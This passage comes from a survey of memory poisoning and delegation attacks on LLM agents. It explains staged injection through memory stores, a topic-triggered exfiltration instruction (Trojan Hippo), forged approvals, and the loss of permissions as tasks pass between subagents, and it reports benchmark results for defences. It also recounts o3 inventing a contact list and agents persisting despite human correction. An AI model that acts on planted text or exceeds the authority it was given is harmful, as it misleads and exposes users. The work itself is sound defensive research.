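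Prismata also labels content by origin (the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, or external parties such as advertisers). It works downwards one layer at a time, fixing each layer's labels before showing the labelling model the next. Once a heading such as "Reviews" indicates user content, everything below it gets that label. Ordinary code then hides what the task doesn't need, makes some of the rest read-only and blocks any click the permissions don't allow.

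Villa and colleagues checked how often this could fail on 5,664 real pages, using language models to annotate them. Of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content, only 1.2% had an element beneath them in the tree that could be clicked or filled in. In 94 cases (about 0.1%), the labeller would have had no earlier cue to rely on.

They then used three kinds of fake pop-up to attack an agent on working copies of websites. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, it lowered task completion from 29.9% to 26.6%. In a separate run of 20 tasks, the cost of model calls rose from about $1.11 to $1.62, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels.

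These results are much better than StruQ's against determined attackers, although the attacks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Prismata limits what the agent can see and do, rather than trying to make the model ignore instructions in data, so an attack that stays within the task's permissions can still work. For example, an agent asked to find the best-reviewed product has to read the reviews, and fake reviews can sway it.

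Villa and colleagues also say that CaMeL, a defence that plans an agent's tool calls in advance, is poorly suited to browsing because a command to click element 101 doesn't show what the click will do. Prismata gets that information from the page. A sentence in a memory store usually has no surrounding tree like the page's, and if the agent saved a note about a review, the note would not automatically keep the review's label.

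### Stored text changes on the way

A web database returns exactly what a visitor typed, but agent memory often returns a reworded version. Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a tentative remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both restated it confidently as fact every time, while a simple store that kept the original wording never did. Since the models in Kwon's other test responded to confident wording, this rewriting can make a planted claim more effective than the attacker's own version. It also causes problems without an attacker, when a remark was once true but the memory never received the correction.

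Keeping the original wording would help with honest mistakes, but an attacker can write confidently from the start. Kwon also tried attaching an "unverified" tag to the rewritten record from mem0. The models' unauthorised-grant rates fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, which is still far too high for access control. A label is more dependable if ordinary code enforces it than if the system relies on the model to heed it.

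Stored XSS alone is too narrow a model for these attacks, partly because agents rewrite the text they process. Xie and colleagues use it to model only the timing of an attack. They model the route on taint propagation, because hostile text may pass through several parts of an agent system before it reaches a sink. An agent might summarise an email, save a preference based on the summary and later copy that preference into a file for a subagent. Xie and colleagues count this as the same attack as long as the stored record derives from the hostile text, even if none of the original words survive.

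Conventional taint analysis can follow a value through a program's operations, but it cannot trace the words of a model's paraphrase back to specific words in the input. A cautious system therefore has to label as untrusted everything the model writes after reading untrusted text, including sentences that the text did not affect.

### Stored text works only some of the time

A stored script normally runs every time. With an agent, each step may fail. Xie and colleagues write the overall success rate as a product:

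$$\frac{N_A}{N} = \frac{N_W}{N} \times \frac{N_I}{N_W} \times \frac{N_A}{N_I}.$$

Out of $N$ attempts, the system saves the hostile content in $N_W$ cases, retrieves it into a later context in $N_I$ of those, and does what the attacker wanted in $N_A$ of those. Suppose the office agent saves the false preference 80% of the time, retrieves it for half of all invoices, and follows it in 60% of the cases where it is retrieved. The chance that the next invoice is misdirected is 24%. But a saved preference stays in memory, and if each invoice after that were an independent trial, the chance that at least one of ten invoices is misdirected would be about 78%.

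Real attack attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, acting as a programming agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Repeated attacks are evidently much less likely to succeed in some situations than in others.

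The wording of an injection also affects whether it succeeds against a language model. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model more strongly treated the injected text, internally, as coming from a more trusted role. A parameterised query is safe whatever the wording, so a programmer can verify the fix by reading the code. An agent that ignores a planted memory ten times in a row may still follow it when the user phrases the next request differently.

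## Delayed injection through memory

A planted memory has to get through several steps before it does any harm, and an attack can fail at each of them. Xie and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

1. Injection: hostile text enters the agent's context through an ordinary channel, such as an email.
2. Persistence: something derived from that text outlives the session in a persistent store.
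3. Incorporation: a later session brings the stored material back into the model's context.
4. Activation: the material changes an answer, a decision or a tool call in the way the attacker wanted.

In the invoice example, the outsider's email arrives on Monday, and the memory system saves the false preference. Three weeks later, retrieval returns it, and the agent adds the second recipient.

### Where attacks fail

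The end-to-end success rate, as explained earlier, is the product of the write rate (for persistence), the incorporation rate and the activation rate, each counted among the attempts that got through the stage before. Two agents can therefore have similar overall results for quite different reasons, like these two models running a simulated online shop:

| Model | Write | Incorporation | Activation | End-to-end |
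|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

GLM-5.1 usually didn't save the hostile text. When it did, it nearly always read the text in a later session, and every time it read the text, it did what the attacker wanted. Llama saved almost everything but mostly ignored it afterwards.

This matters if a developer changes the memory software. Across all the models, 71.3% of the failed writes were explicit refusals, but many memory systems save material without the agent's approval. If such a system saved everything, attacks on GLM-5.1 would succeed 93% of the time, assuming the model's other two rates stayed the same. Llama's attack success rate would rise only from 28% to 29%.

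The figures come from XSPI-Bench, a set of 486 test cases in e-commerce, travel and finance. The agent has a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. After the first session, Xie and colleagues delete the conversation and keep only what the agent stored. A new session then receives a harmless request. The success rate of the attacks averaged 41.9% across five models. It ranged from 7.5% for Llama in the travel cases to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance.

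Success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks meant to plant a false fact worked 73.6% of the time, those meant to change what the agent did with its tools 35.5%, and those meant to bias its choice between options only 6.8%. The context may contain nothing that contradicts a false fact, whereas a planted preference competes with the agent's existing criteria. The invoice attack would belong to the second group because it changes who receives an email, even though the memory system stores it as a preference.

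Where the agent saved the text also affected whether it reached the model. Material in stores that load automatically into every session always reached it, but material in stores the agent has to search did so only about half the time. In 79.4% of the retrieval failures, the agent never ran a search. These failures protect the user by accident, but they hide the user's real preferences just as often.

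XSPI-Bench probably overstates how easily a stranger can get text saved. Its first session sends the adversarial text to the agent as a request, which agents are supposed to carry out. An agent may ignore the same text halfway down a web page that it opened for another reason. The incorporation and activation rates are less affected because they cover only text that is already saved.

### Four ways into memory

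What an outsider needs to write depends on how the agent decides what to save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* distinguishes four write channels:

- Explicit instruction: some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
- Standing policy: the developer's instructions tell the agent to save anything that seems useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction: the software condenses a long session, and the summary goes into memory.
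- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a finished task into a reusable set of steps, often called a skill.

Injected text has to look like an instruction only in the first channel. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, so a false statement can enter memory if it seems relevant. The false invoice preference most closely resembles the second channel.

The study ran the 3,240 attack cases in its benchmark, MPBench, on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model gpt-oss-120b. The planted content entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it influenced a related request in a new session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

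Since the model was the same, the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its memory sooner. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The difference was largest for false facts written to look like ordinary knowledge, of which OpenClaw saved 8% and HERMES 65%.

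Of the two programs, only HERMES writes its own skills. In 58% of the attempts that targeted skills, a planted step was saved in one, and the agent followed it in 62% of the later tests. Poisoned skills may be worse than false facts in the long run, because HERMES revises skills after use and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. A planted step that causes no errors could therefore become more established with each use, although the benchmark did not measure this.

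These results come from a single model. For email, web browsing and Slack, the benchmark also placed the hostile text, labelled as untrusted, next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. Real agents may save more or less than these results suggest.

### One poisoned result, many later tasks

Measuring how long a planted memory stays active takes more than one follow-up request. MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests an agent on 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks each, with five memory systems. Hostile text appears once, at the end of a tool result and usually in the first task, and everything after it is ordinary work. The text contains an instruction to do something easy to check, such as recommending a particular hotel.

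The benchmark measures several things about the later sessions:

- Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns at least one item carrying the planted text, a reworded version or a fragment of it.
- Persistence means that a retrieved item is one of the original records from the poisoned session.
- Propagation means that it is a record which a later session wrote or rewrote.
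- Reach measures behaviour, and comes in two forms:

$$\text{reach per run} = \frac{\text{runs with at least one affected later task}}{\text{all runs}}, \qquad \text{reach per task} = \frac{\text{affected later tasks}}{\text{all later tasks}}.$$

Reach per run and reach per task both exclude the poisoned session, and they can differ a lot. If an attack affects one task out of ten in half of the runs and none in the rest, reach is 50% per run and 5% per task.

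The comparison between two of the memory systems is especially clear. A-MEM keeps each session as a note and searches the notes. Graphiti also keeps the full session, but it extracts facts about people and things and returns only those facts. With GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, as the agent, the results were:

| Measure | A-MEM | Graphiti |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text saved | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved in later sessions | 89.8% | 33.4% |
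| Acted on when retrieved | 23.4% | 23.2% |
| Reach per task | 21.0% | 7.8% |
| Reach per run | 45.7% | 24.7% |

A-MEM and Graphiti both saved nearly everything, and the agent obeyed the injections it retrieved at about the same rate (0.234 with A-MEM and 0.232 with Graphiti). Nearly all of the gap in attack success comes from retrieval. The retrieval rate was 0.898 for A-MEM and 0.334 for Graphiti, which gives overall success rates of 0.210 and 0.078. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned.

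Graphiti's narrower retrieval may lead to fewer correct answers. In later tests with longer histories, 70% of answers to questions about the user's old conversations were correct with Graphiti, compared with 77% with A-MEM.

Propagation makes cleanup harder, because someone who found the hostile email and deleted the memories saved that day would miss the later copies. Among retrievals that contained planted text, 40% with A-MEM and 18% with Graphiti included at least one record from after the poisoned session. With A-MEM, 8% contained only such records.

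Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which is unusual for an assistant in daily use. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the longer, mixed sequences after loading each memory system with about 50 earlier harmless conversations. The effect shrank everywhere:

| Memory system | Reach per task, empty memory | Reach per task, with history | Reach per run, empty memory | Reach per run, with history |
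|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The planted text now had to compete with many real memories for a place in the search results. The results changed most for Letta, which has a small core memory that it shows the agent in every session. When memory started empty, the planted text could end up in that core. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to it. With a history in place, Letta retrieved the planted text in only 8% of later tasks, and the agent did not act on it in any of 124 runs. But existing memories are not a dependable defence, because with Memora the attack still took effect at least once in nearly half of the runs.

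In the shorter sequences that started from an empty memory, tuning the attack text to each memory system raised reach per task by about 2 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 for Letta. Changing the model also had large effects. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved the tuned text in 38% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in 0.3% of them.

### Memories that wait for a topic

An attacker may not need to affect many tasks if the planted memory comes up at the right moment. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning. In this attack, a user asks an assistant about a document, and text in the document causes the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The researchers tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models. Some memories concerned the assistant's opinions and style, and others concerned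 actions such as handling files.

GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about behaviour and 91.5% of those about actions when it controlled its own memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, saving 64.2% and 6.5%, and it often refused openly where other models ignored the text. The software around the model also matters, as GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

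To test the later stages separately, Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories among real ones in a store and started new conversations. A model that selected relevant memories picked the false one at least 90% of the time when the conversation was on a related topic, and at most 18% of the time otherwise. When a relevant false memory about actions was in the context, the agent followed it 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

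Across all stages combined, attacks on related topics succeeded 41% to 74% of the time for behaviour and 3% to 66% of the time for actions. On unrelated topics, the rate never exceeded 5%. The average success rate across all of a user's conversations can therefore be low even when the risk is high in the few that matter to the attacker.

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets high-stakes conversations. A simulated email assistant reads one hostile message, which leaves an instruction in its memory. The instruction has no effect until the user brings up money, health, tax, legal trouble or identity documents. The assistant then emails the attacker what the user said.

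The tests covered four kinds of memory: a list of notes that the agent maintains, facts that mem0 extracts, a searchable store of conversation fragments, and the plain conversation history. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro still worked 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the memory. On GPT-5-mini it worked 15% of the time with the list of notes and 60% to 85% with the others. Each figure is based on only about 20 test conversations, and reordering the harmless sessions could change the result considerably.

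This result is compatible with MemoryDojo's finding that harmless conversations weakened the attack, because the two studies tested different conditions. MemoryDojo's extra conversations came before the poisoned result, when they could affect how the memory system stored it, while Piet and colleagues' came after. Piet and colleagues also fitted each attack to one topic and one kind of memory and tested it only when that topic came up, whereas MemoryDojo counts every later task. *Trojan Hippo* therefore better represents an attacker who knows roughly what the victim will discuss, and MemoryDojo better represents one who sends the same text to everybody.

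None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026. Those models resist ordinary injection much better, so the success rates may now be lower, but it is less clear that the models would reject a plausible false memory.

### Filters on stored text

One defence is to scan text for injections, either when it arrives or when the agent retrieves it from memory. The four filters that Xie and colleagues tested missed most hostile texts at both points. PIGuard did best each time, while the weakest filter caught none on arrival and 0.4% on retrieval in a later session.

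*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports better detection, but it also counts false alarms, which are severe for two of the four filters:

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injections, does best, but it caught only 43% of the attacks that looked like ordinary information, compared with 84% of those that contained recognisable commands. Retraining the filters on memory attacks helped a little at best. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.7% and its false alarm rate to 5.3%, while the adapted PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than before.

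Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even wider gap. They wrote each attack on an office assistant in two versions, one as a firm instruction and one as a false fact or polite request. PromptArmor, this time running on an OpenAI model, detected 85% of the firm instructions and 6% of the false facts and polite requests. DataFilter detected no attacks in either version.

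At the extreme, the injected text is only a false statement. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the filter in Aegis, a memory product from the author's own company. The filter caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections. Karunanidhi then added 360 false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists on a user's music account, to the memories behind 120 test questions. The filter stopped none of them. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, but one came first in every search because their wording resembled the questions. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

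Karunanidhi argues that a better filter wouldn't help, because nothing in a well-written false statement distinguishes it from a true one. This seems right for any filter that sees only the text, but a check against an outside record could still catch the error, as the staff directory did in Kwon's experiment with access requests. *MemPoison* points out that some records do harm only in combination, and filters that check one record at a time also miss these.

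Ordinary users may hardly notice such checks. *The Price of Safety* tested two of them on harmless conversations. A model that screened incoming messages blocked 9 out of 2,250, and one that screened retrieved memories dropped 2.2% of those memories. Neither measurably lowered the accuracy of answers, though the study could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the first check, but the paper does not count this as a benefit, because blocking one message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards. Even without a measurable loss of accuracy, the second check withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether such mild filters would stop any.

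### Restricting what memory can do

Other defences change what the agent saves, retrieves or does afterwards. The easiest to add is a better set of instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues told assistants not to form memories from outside documents. A simple version of this instruction worked completely on Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly at all on GPT-5.4, which still saved 97% of the false memories about behaviour. An automatically improved version cut the rate to 6% or less on all six models. When attackers adapted to that version, the rate rose again to 65% on Kimi-K2.6 and above 20% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

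Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, a separate gatekeeper that uses a language model to score each proposed memory on criteria such as its source, whether it contains instructions and whether it contradicts other memories. Ordinary code turns most of the scores into a decision, and a second model checks whether hostile text might have manipulated the first. Another check screens memories when they are retrieved. Without a defence, the agents stored 98% of the attacks and acted on about 60%. With the strictest settings, the overall attack success rate averaged below 12% for three of the four models and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the agents remained nearly as useful on the researchers' own office tasks. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about AM-Sentry, and the experience with improved instructions suggests that such attackers would succeed more often.

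Aegis, the product Karunanidhi tested, also has a defence at retrieval. It ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of the channel they came through. Internal memories score 0.7 for trust and untrusted ones 0. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory comes out ahead if its advantage in similarity satisfies

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s},$$

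where $w_t$ is the weight on trust and $w_s$ the weight on similarity. The product shipped with weights of 0.15 and 0.60, which makes the threshold 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did practically nothing.

Karunanidhi raised the threshold to 0.544 by changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45. Accuracy under attack recovered from 30% to 47.5%. But when the correct information had come through an untrusted channel, the same setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4% even without an attack, because the true answers never appeared in the search results. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved material can be untrusted, instead of lowering the score of untrusted material, but has not built this.

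Piet and colleagues tested four simple rules that don't depend on judging the text. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable store of conversation fragments show the trade-off:

| Rule | Attack success | Average task success without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing after the agent has read the inbox | 5% | 71% |
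| Store text in pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending once untrusted text has entered the session | 0% | 71% |

Gemini also leaked data in 5% of cases when it had no memory, presumably because the hostile email was still in the inbox. Some of the remaining 5% may therefore be unrelated to memory.

The rules don't suit memory that the agent maintains as its own list of notes. The software can't reliably restrict the list to what the user said, and attacks still succeeded 85% of the time with the 80-character limit in place.

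Average scores also don't show which tasks fail. An assistant that saves only the user's messages forgets its own suggestions, such as a study plan it drew up last week. If it saves nothing after reading the inbox, it can't remember a new contact's details from an email.

The last rule labels each memory saved after the agent has read untrusted text. Retrieving a labelled memory counts as reading untrusted text, so the agent is also blocked from sending in any later session that retrieves one. This stops the attack whatever the model does. The rule also prevents the agent from reading an email and answering it without the user's help. In the invoice example, the label on the false preference would block the whole October email, including the customer's copy.

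## Paths through intermediate tasks and subagents

Hostile text can lead to a dangerous action indirectly even without long-term memory. A long job involves summaries, draft files, tickets and messages between agents, any of which can carry an outsider's words, or a paraphrase of them, from the agent that read them to an agent that acts on them.

Each time an agent passes text on, the text tends to lose the signs of where it came from and gain that agent's standing. An office agent that opens a stranger's email has the sender's address in its context. If it copies the main points into a ticket, the next agent sees only a ticket from a fellow agent. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls the missing origin "provenance loss" and the undeserved standing "safety attribute laundering". The content may survive intact, but later agents lose the means of distinguishing outside data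 from, say, an authorised policy.

### How text loses its origin

This can happen without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file named after the list, and the other agents treated the file's name and its place in the shared folder as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

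Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how dropping the word "unverified" from a hand-over affects whether a model approves risky requests. The test used 40 requests, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, each with a note that the action was authorised. A model acting as a safety monitor approved or refused each one. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the requests when the note was marked "unverified" and 60% when it wasn't. The rates for Qwen2.5-14B were 9% and 98%. Three other models approved nearly 90% or more with or without the mark.

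Ordinary processing often removes the mark. Summarising models lost its meaning in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compress notes for memory lost it in 36% to 90%. When Hu chained a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor together, approval of risky requests rose from 5% or less to between 57% and 81%.

Even when the mark survived, the monitors also refused 47% to 100% of harmless requests. The mark had made them more cautious overall, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Hu tested mostly small, older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The recommended fix is to store the verification status in a separate field that is passed along with the claim.

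Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that the software around the model can determine whether a summary preserves a text's origin. Before compacting a long conversation, five of the nine programming agents in the study turn it into one plain text, with a written label before each message to show who wrote it. Outside text can imitate these labels. The other four agents, including Codex, keep the author in a separate field that outside text can't change. In the first five, the summary attributed outside text to the user in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened in the other four, whose summaries often kept the text but correctly described it as coming from a document.

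A false attribution does not always lead to a harmful action. When the context was nearly full, which is when real agents summarise, the agent acted on a false approval in roughly 20% to 40% of runs.

Before joining the messages together, the software should escape anything in outside text that looks like a label, a familiar technique from web programming. Ordinary code can also compare what the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages, which the program still has. This check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. An instruction to the summarising model stopped only 13% to 25% of them. Neither escaping labels nor checking attributions prevents text from swaying the agent when its origin is correctly recorded.

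### The confused deputy

Borrowed standing becomes dangerous when an outsider can use it to get the next agent to exercise authority the outsider lacks. This is the confused deputy problem, and David C compared prompt injection to it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

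Hardy argued against fixing this with stricter file name checks, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and the set of sensitive files kept changing. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user but could not state which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and would not have had one.

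An agent is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler because an outsider's request to an agent can be one sentence in an email, whereas the compiler's user had to supply a file name in the place meant for it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a probabilistic model decides which action to take, and that several agents and services may each hold part of the authority.

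It is easy to lump together three different failures that Reid and colleagues' report covers:

- An agent accepts a request from another agent that lacks permission. For example, a research agent that cannot send mail asks a mail agent to send something, and the mail agent treats the request as legitimate.
- An agent hands on a task without its limits. The user allowed only reading, but the subagent works with all the permissions that its usual job requires.
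- The system fails to withdraw a permission in mid-task. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

These cases need different remedies. The mail agent should check whether the person behind the request has authorised the action, instead of taking a colleague's request as proof. A subagent should receive only the permissions its part of the work requires. The purchasing agent should check its limit again just before committing to the deal. Narrow permissions would not have helped there, because the $20,000 limit was precise but out of date.

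Giving permissions an expiry date helps only partly. Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential may outlast its task or expire before the task is finished. Subagents can also keep running after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them, unless the shutdown also stops them.

### A read-only task that ends in a write

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a path of six steps. It is a constructed example, not an incident:

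1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for a further action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance subagent without the read-only limit. **The limit is lost at this step.**
5. The tool receives a valid credential and carries out the write.
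6. The service at the end can identify the caller, but it cannot tell that an email led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had allowed.

The injection succeeds at step 3, when the orchestrator takes up the outsider's request, but it could still be harmless. If the read-only limit had been passed on to the finance subagent and enforced by ordinary code, the write would have failed even if the email had fooled both agents. Step 4 is the better place to intervene because engineers know how to pass on a restriction, whereas nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in an email.

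Surapani and colleagues recommend considering two graphs. The first shows who gave authority to whom, and here it runs from the user through the orchestrator and the subagent to the tool. The second shows where information came from, and it runs from the email through the same two agents to the same tool. The flow graph used here is the second kind. Because both paths pass through the same agents, the outsider's request can reach the tool with the user's authority. The check at the tool therefore needs to use both graphs.

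A limit also has to be specific enough to block the attack. In the original invoice example, the user did ask the agent to send mail, so a general permission to send mail would let the misdirected invoice through. The limit would have to name the customer's address. Common permissions such as `email.send` specify neither a recipient nor a task, and users rarely state them, so a person or program must turn the request into precise limits. If the agent does this after it has read the hostile text, the outsider may influence the limits as well.

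Passing a limit along is also not enough unless someone compares it with the previous one. For each hand-over $i$, the permissions should satisfy

$$\text{Scope}_{i+1} \subseteq \text{Scope}_i.$$

An agent may pass on only permissions that it has. The six-step path breaks this rule because the user allows only {read}, but the finance subagent works with {read, write}.

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a system without this comparison. In their simulation, a medical reimbursement passes between a client and agents for a patient, a hospital and an insurer. Each request carries a signature and a protected record of the original authorisation. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. The exception, in an isolated test of one component, was an added permission to approve reimbursements. The component checked that the correct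 participants appeared in the correct order, but not whether one had gained a permission along the way.

In a separate test, the hospital agent received the secret key that protects the authorisation record. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and produced a new record that passed every check. Because the agents shared this key, the insurer's agent could not tell whether the patient's agent or the hospital's had set the amount. A later agent needs a way to verify a limit against whoever originally set it. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves delegation between autonomous agents.

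### An experiment with four agents

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied whether a final check can contain the damage after an earlier agent fails. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieves information, a Validator reviews the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times in each main condition.

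The Executor can require a signed approval that is valid for one task and one use. It can also check the action against a written policy of what is permitted, and this check does not depend on any other agent's output.

There were two attacks. In "memory poisoning", a compromised routine replaces the Validator and forges its approval, using the secret signing key. In "agent hijacking", the Researcher retrieves a document with a false claim that the task already has approval, and the Validator sees a summary without its source. Safin and colleagues score the failed review separately from the harmful action:

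$$\text{unsafe action rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe tasks executed}}{\text{all unsafe tasks}},$$

$$\text{judgment bypass rate} = \frac{\text{attacked unsafe tasks with a bypassed review}}{\text{all attacked unsafe tasks}}.$$

The results were:

| Attack | Executor's safeguards | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
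| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The bypass rate for memory poisoning had to be 100%, because the attack replaces the Validator instead of persuading it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often planted text would corrupt a real reviewer. The 0% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy in the main test was a copy of the labels used for scoring. A second policy, written without those labels, also stopped every unsafe action, but the same team had written the tasks.

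Testing each safeguard separately gave a more useful result. Against an attacker with the signing key, the signature alone was no better than no protection, and the policy check alone was as good as both together. This matches the €9,000 case, because a valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved the action, not that the action was permitted. Signatures should still stop attackers without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that.

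Agent hijacking never caused an unsafe action, but the false approval led the Validator to block about half of the safe tasks. The safeguards can't explain the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they apply only after the Validator has approved something.

The researchers then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims of prior approval before the Validator sees them. The share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. The Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor stopped those. These results come from one model and one rather conspicuous false claim. A subtler claim might get past the Validator more often.

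### What agent frameworks leave to the developer

Few developers get a policy check like this by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything a model writes and ask whether the surrounding software would still confine the agent to its task. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen credential, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised subagent with more permissions than it needs.

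The researchers examined three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. None of the four prevented any of the threats by default. MCP offered the only partial protection, by tying a credential to one server, which limits what a thief can do with it.

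Dantuluri and Sundi also list eight things that a secure system should provide:

- a record that traces each permission back to a person
- permissions that can only shrink at a hand-over
- credentials that work only for their holder
- short-lived credentials
- regular replacement of keys
- prompt withdrawal of permissions
- a tamper-evident log
- decisions about access made outside the model

The three frameworks provide none of these by default. MCP provides short-lived credentials and parts of several others, but it doesn't reduce permissions from one agent to the next. The paper's two tables differ on how well MCP covers key replacement, withdrawal and logging, so its coverage of those three is uncertain. The frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, and the finding applies to cases where developers haven't added the missing checks themselves.

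To close the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, ordinary code between agents and tools that narrows permissions at each hand-over and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited a general credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, negligible next to the time a model call takes.

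The contrast follows largely from the simulation's design. Each subagent was given a short list of permitted actions, which the broker enforced. In practice, the hard part is working out that list from a request like "summarise the invoices", and the broker did not have to do this. The tests also included no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The result is good evidence that enforcing narrow permissions adds little overhead, but weaker evidence that choosing them is easy.

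### Does splitting the work make agents safer?

Developers sometimes divide work among agents so that the one with the dangerous tools never reads a malicious page. But the agents must communicate to be useful, and each message between them has to be trustworthy. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests in which injections succeeded 43% of the time through tool outputs and 31% through messages between agents. Four safeguards outside the prompt reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%.

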